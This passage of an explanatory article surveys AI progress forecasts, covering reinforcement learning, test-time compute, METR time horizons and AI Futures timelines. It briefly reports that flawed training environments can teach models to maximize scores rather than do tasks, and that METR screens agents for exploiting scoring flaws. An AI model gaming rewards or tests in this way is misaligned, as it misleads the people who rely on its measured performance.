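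The constant c, the yearly gain among models that predict text equally well, came to 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. The result changed little whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture, which also weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models.

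Even a perfect forecast of the loss would have missed that half. OpenAI's loss also fell steeply, yet its scores on Epoch AI's capability index and a similar one from METR show no break in early 2026. In a preliminary note that METR published in December, three of its researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, Techkoll reports. Progress in that skill could have raised scores while the loss barely moved. If that progress then slowed as the loss fell, overall progress would have looked steady.

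### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the stage after pretraining in which developers reward a model for solving problems that a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, without adding any, to make successful attempts more likely.

The method yields little information per attempt. Ten thousand tokens of ordinary text give a model 10,000 predictions to improve on, but a 10,000-token attempt at a problem may end in a single verdict, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average verdict carries about a hundredth of a bit. With a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which performs about 10^11 FLOP per token, each success would take about 10^18 FLOP, or $2.50 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At one success in a million, it would cost $2,500,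 and the model learns almost nothing from a problem it never solves. Pretraining still matters because it makes the first successes likely enough to find. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

The benefits also vary between tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on three of its four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. It also warns that more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

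Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task, and Kaplan links some recent misbehavior to faulty environments, according to 机器之心.

### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation a model performs while working on a task. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies together. This can replace some of the scale needed in training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which have the same number of parameters, are an example.

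Longer reasoning does not help every model indefinitely. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes a model trained on at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. It may improve up to that length but do no better with a million tokens. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 were like this. Other models keep improving far beyond the lengths used in their training, which he calls compute extrapolation. He believes companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. It probably works best where a model can recognize partial progress, as in mathematics.

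Tillman proposes two measurements of how a model performs beyond its training length. The ceiling is the multiple of the training length at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond the training length divided by the gain the earlier trend would have given, so a model with a slope of 0.5 gains half as much as that trend implied. Outsiders can rarely measure either, because companies don't publish how much compute each practice problem received.

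A developer pays to train a model once, but test-time compute costs money on every task. V4-Pro would use about 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens, which costs about 25 cents at the rate above, so a billion tokens would cost about $250. That is little to spend on a valuable proof but far too much to spend on answering a customer's question about a refund. A company that ran 100 million tasks of a billion tokens each would spend $25 billion, far more than it costs to train any existing model.

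The Survival Game's language tests give models no time to reason, so a model could become far better at solving problems while its decay rate on web text stayed the same.

### Why parameter counts are a poor guide

Plotting models by parameter count also requires choosing whether to count all parameters or only the active ones, meaning those used for each token. The Qwen2.5 models behind Zhan and colleagues' projection all use every parameter for every token, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, or about one in 27. Counting Kimi K3's active parameters instead of its total shifts its place on the 70-year calendar by seven years.

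Total and active parameter counts have moved in opposite directions. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and used all of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many in total but activates about 40% fewer than GPT-3, and V4-Pro activates only 49 billion. Both are far more capable than GPT-3 and do less arithmetic per token.

Total parameter counts haven't grown steadily either. From GPT-3 to Kimi K3 they doubled about every 18 months, the rate that Zhan and colleagues assume. But Google had described the Switch Transformer, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in January 2021, and the record less than doubled in the five and a half years between that model and Kimi K3. OpenAI followed GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, with GPT-5.2, which predicted text less well but was more useful.

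### What efficiency does to the 70 years

On the original calendar, a single improvement that cuts the required number of parameters tenfold saves five years. An improvement that repeats every year saves much more. Let e be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, measured in compute. Since model size grows with the square root of compute, the required size shrinks by a factor of √e a year, while an 18-month doubling increases the size that hardware can hold by 1.59. Closing a gap of 14 orders of magnitude then takes

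T = 14 / (log10(1.59) + ½ log10(e))

years. For training, the gap is 28 orders of magnitude and the full gain counts:

T = 28 / (log10(1.59) + log10(e))

The table compares gains that continue for ever with gains that run out. As in the original projection, spending stays constant.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until hardware can hold the model | Years until hardware can train it |
|---|---|---|
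| None | 70 | 140 |
| 3-fold, without end | 32 | 41 |
| 10-fold, without end | 20 | 23 |
| 3-fold, until the total reaches 1,000-fold | 62 | 125 |
| 10-fold, until the total reaches 1,000,000-fold | 55 | 110 |

How much time better methods save depends more on how long the gains last than on how fast they are now. If methods keep improving threefold a year, close to the recent rate, they cut the 70 years by more than half. If the gains stop after a thousandfold improvement, the limit Cotra used for her medium-horizon anchor, they save only about eight years.

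Efficiency gains for models of today's ability can't continue at this rate for 41 years. By then efficiency would have risen by a factor of 5 × 10^19, and a training run equivalent to V4-Pro's would take about 200,000 FLOP. V4-Pro does half a million times as much arithmetic to process one token. No method could train a model with that much knowledge in so few operations, so the gains must end well before then. Gains that grow with scale partly escape this limit, since they could be modest for a model like V4-Pro and enormous for one trained with 10^54 FLOP. But nobody can benefit from them until hardware reaches those scales, and energy limits make that doubtful.

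Progress could also speed up before it ends. Researchers who model this possibility, Davidson among them, use a ratio called r:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If AI does the research, more efficient software increases the research input. When r is above 1, doubling that input more than doubles efficiency, so progress accelerates even without new chips. When r is below 1, diminishing returns cause progress to fade. Estimating r involves all the difficulties of measuring efficiency, including how to account for the gains that come from larger runs. Davidson guesses that these gains are small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. He has asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

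## Autonomy measured by task length, and how the projections have fared

Projections from loss, word rankings and brains all require an argument that some point on a technical scale amounts to autonomy. METR's time horizon is a closer measure of autonomy because it tracks the length of the work an agent can finish without help. METR plots it against each model's release date. Extending that trend gives a date without any estimate of parameters or cost, though several forecasters have since linked it back to compute.

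### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and reviewers look for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

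METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each agent's results. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t / h)^k equals 1/4. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, about the ratio in METR's data, k is about 0.86. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of two hours and a 90% horizon of about 47 minutes.

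The horizon describes task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chances on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

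### Seven months, then four, then three

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend held for real software work, agents would be able to do many month-long tasks within five years.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table shows the revised estimates for some leading models. The last row comes from Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence.

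| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

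The assumed doubling time greatly affects the projected dates of distant milestones. The next table extends each trend from Opus 4.6's task length of 12 hours, counting a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 3.6-fold | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 6.9-fold | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
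| 89 days (models since 2024) | 17-fold | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too, because the interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of growth at the middle rate. Epoch AI puts the speedup that came with reasoning models at two to three times, but it could not determine a precise rate of growth because several accelerating curves fitted the data nearly as well as two straight lines.

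The test has also become too easy for recent models, which fail few of its tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. In its update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

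### What a time horizon leaves out

Estimates of a model's time horizon depend on the tasks used to measure it. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Horizons differ even more between fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

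The human times are also uncertain, because METR's method ignores failed attempts and treats each average as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results without those simplifications. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR tended to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

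Another assumption is that a tenfold increase in task length always adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated how difficulty for AI depends on human time from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but climbed steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch may explain part of the trend's early speed, but recent models' horizons are well beyond it.

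Automatic scoring makes agents look more useful than they are. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR reports that the agents succeeded substantially less often when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In a later study, described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the tests.

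A time horizon also doesn't specify the agent's budget. For work with a numerical score, METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, whose contributors had already cut the time to about 86 seconds.

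Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. METR let six agents spend more than $10,000 in total. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but no agent's expenditure horizon exceeded about $3,000, which is what a little over 1% of improvement costs when humans do the work. METR's setup was probably wasteful, since experiments accounted for most of the cost, but METR doesn't expect a cheaper setup to change the horizons much.

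### From compute to task length

Whether horizons keep growing depends partly on why they have grown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, attribute the growth to compute. They assume that a model's horizon depends only on its effective training compute. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, so that algorithmic progress is limited by the compute available for experiments rather than by the number of researchers, human or artificial. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's compute, then

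g_h = γ × (1 + m) × g_C

where g_h and g_C are the growth rates of the horizon and of compute on a logarithmic scale. The constant γ is the exponent that links horizon to effective compute, and m is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

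Their figures allow a rough estimate of γ. OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons both grew about 3.6-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. These rates imply a γ of about 0.5, so doubling the horizon takes about four times as much effective compute. The exponents of 0.05 to 0.1 that Coveney and Succi took from loss curves would suggest a far larger increase. With γ at 0.5, going from 12-hour tasks to year-long ones would take about 28,000 times as much effective compute, far less than the increase needed to train Zhan and colleagues' 10^18-parameter model.

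To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, where the training methods stayed the same. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizon within each family and benchmark. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because developers had trained every size on the same amount of text. Correcting for that with the Chinchilla formula raised the figure to 95%. The evidence is modest because it covers two families and about four orders of magnitude in compute, and most of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores.

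Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, AI would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. It would reach 80% success on them seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they require happen after the slowdown.

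The theory requires horizons and compute to have grown at steady rates, and METR's revised data make that doubtful. Horizons doubled about twice as fast after 2024 as they had over the whole period, but training compute did not grow twice as fast. A new training method seems to have made each increase in compute lengthen horizons more. The theory also assumes that AI researchers could not speed up progress without more chips.

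### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's forecasting model includes the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. Its main milestone was originally the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict when this would happen, the forecasters chose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, converted it into effective compute and estimated when developers would have that much.

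*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much the projected date depends on two judgments. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, and his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The longest 80% horizon was then about three hours. If the doubling time stayed constant, reaching the required horizon would take about 60 months under his old assumptions and 38 under the new ones, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2029. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than constant doubling would give, so they depend on the doubling time getting shorter.

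By August the group considered the method usable but very weak. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply horizons should accelerate as effective compute grows. The group now prefers to set the requirement by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. It estimates the doubling time of uplift minus 1 and extends that trend to the level expected of an Automated Coder.

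In November the forecasts moved much further, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret it as showing that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

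Several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments are worth running, and another extends the share of tasks that Anthropic says it has automated. The group also ran its full model with many possible settings and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May moved the date later, because it implied slower growth between the two months.

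Much of the data behind these methods comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Filtering the model's runs on a single surprising estimate is also risky. The filter keeps the wrong runs if the 1.7 is too high. If the estimate is right, the model may be badly built, because it gave that value such a low probability. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error but did not reach a firm conclusion. METR cautioned that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

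Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reduced the AI Futures model to eight parameters in February 2026. His version also ties automation to effective compute and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR. That is about five years later than AI Futures' November forecast, but the two dates aren't directly comparable because Kwa's result predates the new evidence from Anthropic and uses a different milestone.

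### The 2025 projection beside the results of 2026

Zhan and colleagues project autonomy in mathematics and coding at 10^18 parameters, in about 2055. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave almost the same median date, 2054, for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

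OpenAI's models solved one of them in September 2026. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that the flow can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer has checked it. Mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and an Anthropic researcher, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the record is strong even without this result.

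These models must be far smaller than the projection requires, because no developer has enough chips to run thousands of copies of a 10^18-parameter model at once.

In software, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved on a NanoGPT record that skilled people had been refining for more than a year. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and according to METR, Kwa argues that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Code volume is a loose measure of useful work, but the increase is large for a field that, under the projection, would wait another three decades.

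None of this directly contradicts the measurement behind the projection. The Survival Game's language tests score a model on matching one writer's exact words. A proof can be written in many ways, so a model could solve the problem and still give a low rank to many of the words in another writer's solution. The published decay rates describe models available by early 2025. Anyone who downloads a current open model such as Kimi K3 can see the probability it gives to every word, and could therefore test whether its decay rate lies above the old line.

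The Autonomous Level also depends on rare, extreme failures, which matter much less when a system can check its answers. In the earlier example, the probability of x failures is 1 / ((x + 1)(x + 2)). The decay rate is 2, so the average number of failures is infinite and the system falls far short of the Autonomous Level. But the probability of failing at least n times in a row is only 1 / (n + 1). If the system can recognize a correct answer and stops after 10,000 attempts, it fails in only one case in 10,001, and those rare cases are the ones that make the average infinite.

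Mathematics allows this because a proof checker can reject the failures automatically. A model with a proof checker can therefore be autonomous in practice even when the model alone is not autonomous in Zhan and colleagues' sense. Law, which they place at the same 10^18 parameters, has no such checker, so the proofs of 2026 are little evidence about it. The published successes also don't show how many problems the agents tried and failed to solve.

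The decay rates may be accurate, but the claim about what they imply for mathematics is wrong, because much smaller models have already done original mathematics that almost no human could do. The case against the claim is less complete for coding, because agents still need help with much of their everyday work.

### Where agents still fail

Some of the best evidence of those limits comes from OpenAI's own data on how its researchers use agents, published in *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. High-level planning made up a small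 part of what the agents did.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such records with the time horizon trend. Extending METR's trend through a general capability index gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which makes the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap at OpenAI had widened since June.

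The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation far beyond what METR's test could measure reliably. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as stated, because no agent can reach 80% at any length if more than a fifth of the delegated tasks are impossible. This effect may be present in OpenAI's data, where a 46% success rate at two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours. That is roughly ten times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times in METR's tests. Naam discusses the objection about impossible tasks and stands by the conclusion. Even the 50% horizon of about two hours is far below what METR's test would suggest for current models, so a large gap between clean tests and real research remains.

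Models seem particularly weak at judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

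### How other recent forecasts scored

Most forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, though by much less than Zhan and colleagues. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and expecting whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

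Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. His forecast that METR's 80% horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026 appears to be on track. Most forecasters expected three hours, which models reached in April.

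He gives two main reasons for the misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a logarithmic scale, 2% to 4% is as large a step as 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly without any change in the underlying pace.

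The *AI 2027* scenario was among the more accurate forecasts, though many readers thought it extreme and progress was slower than it predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

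Forecasts of little change in the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared.
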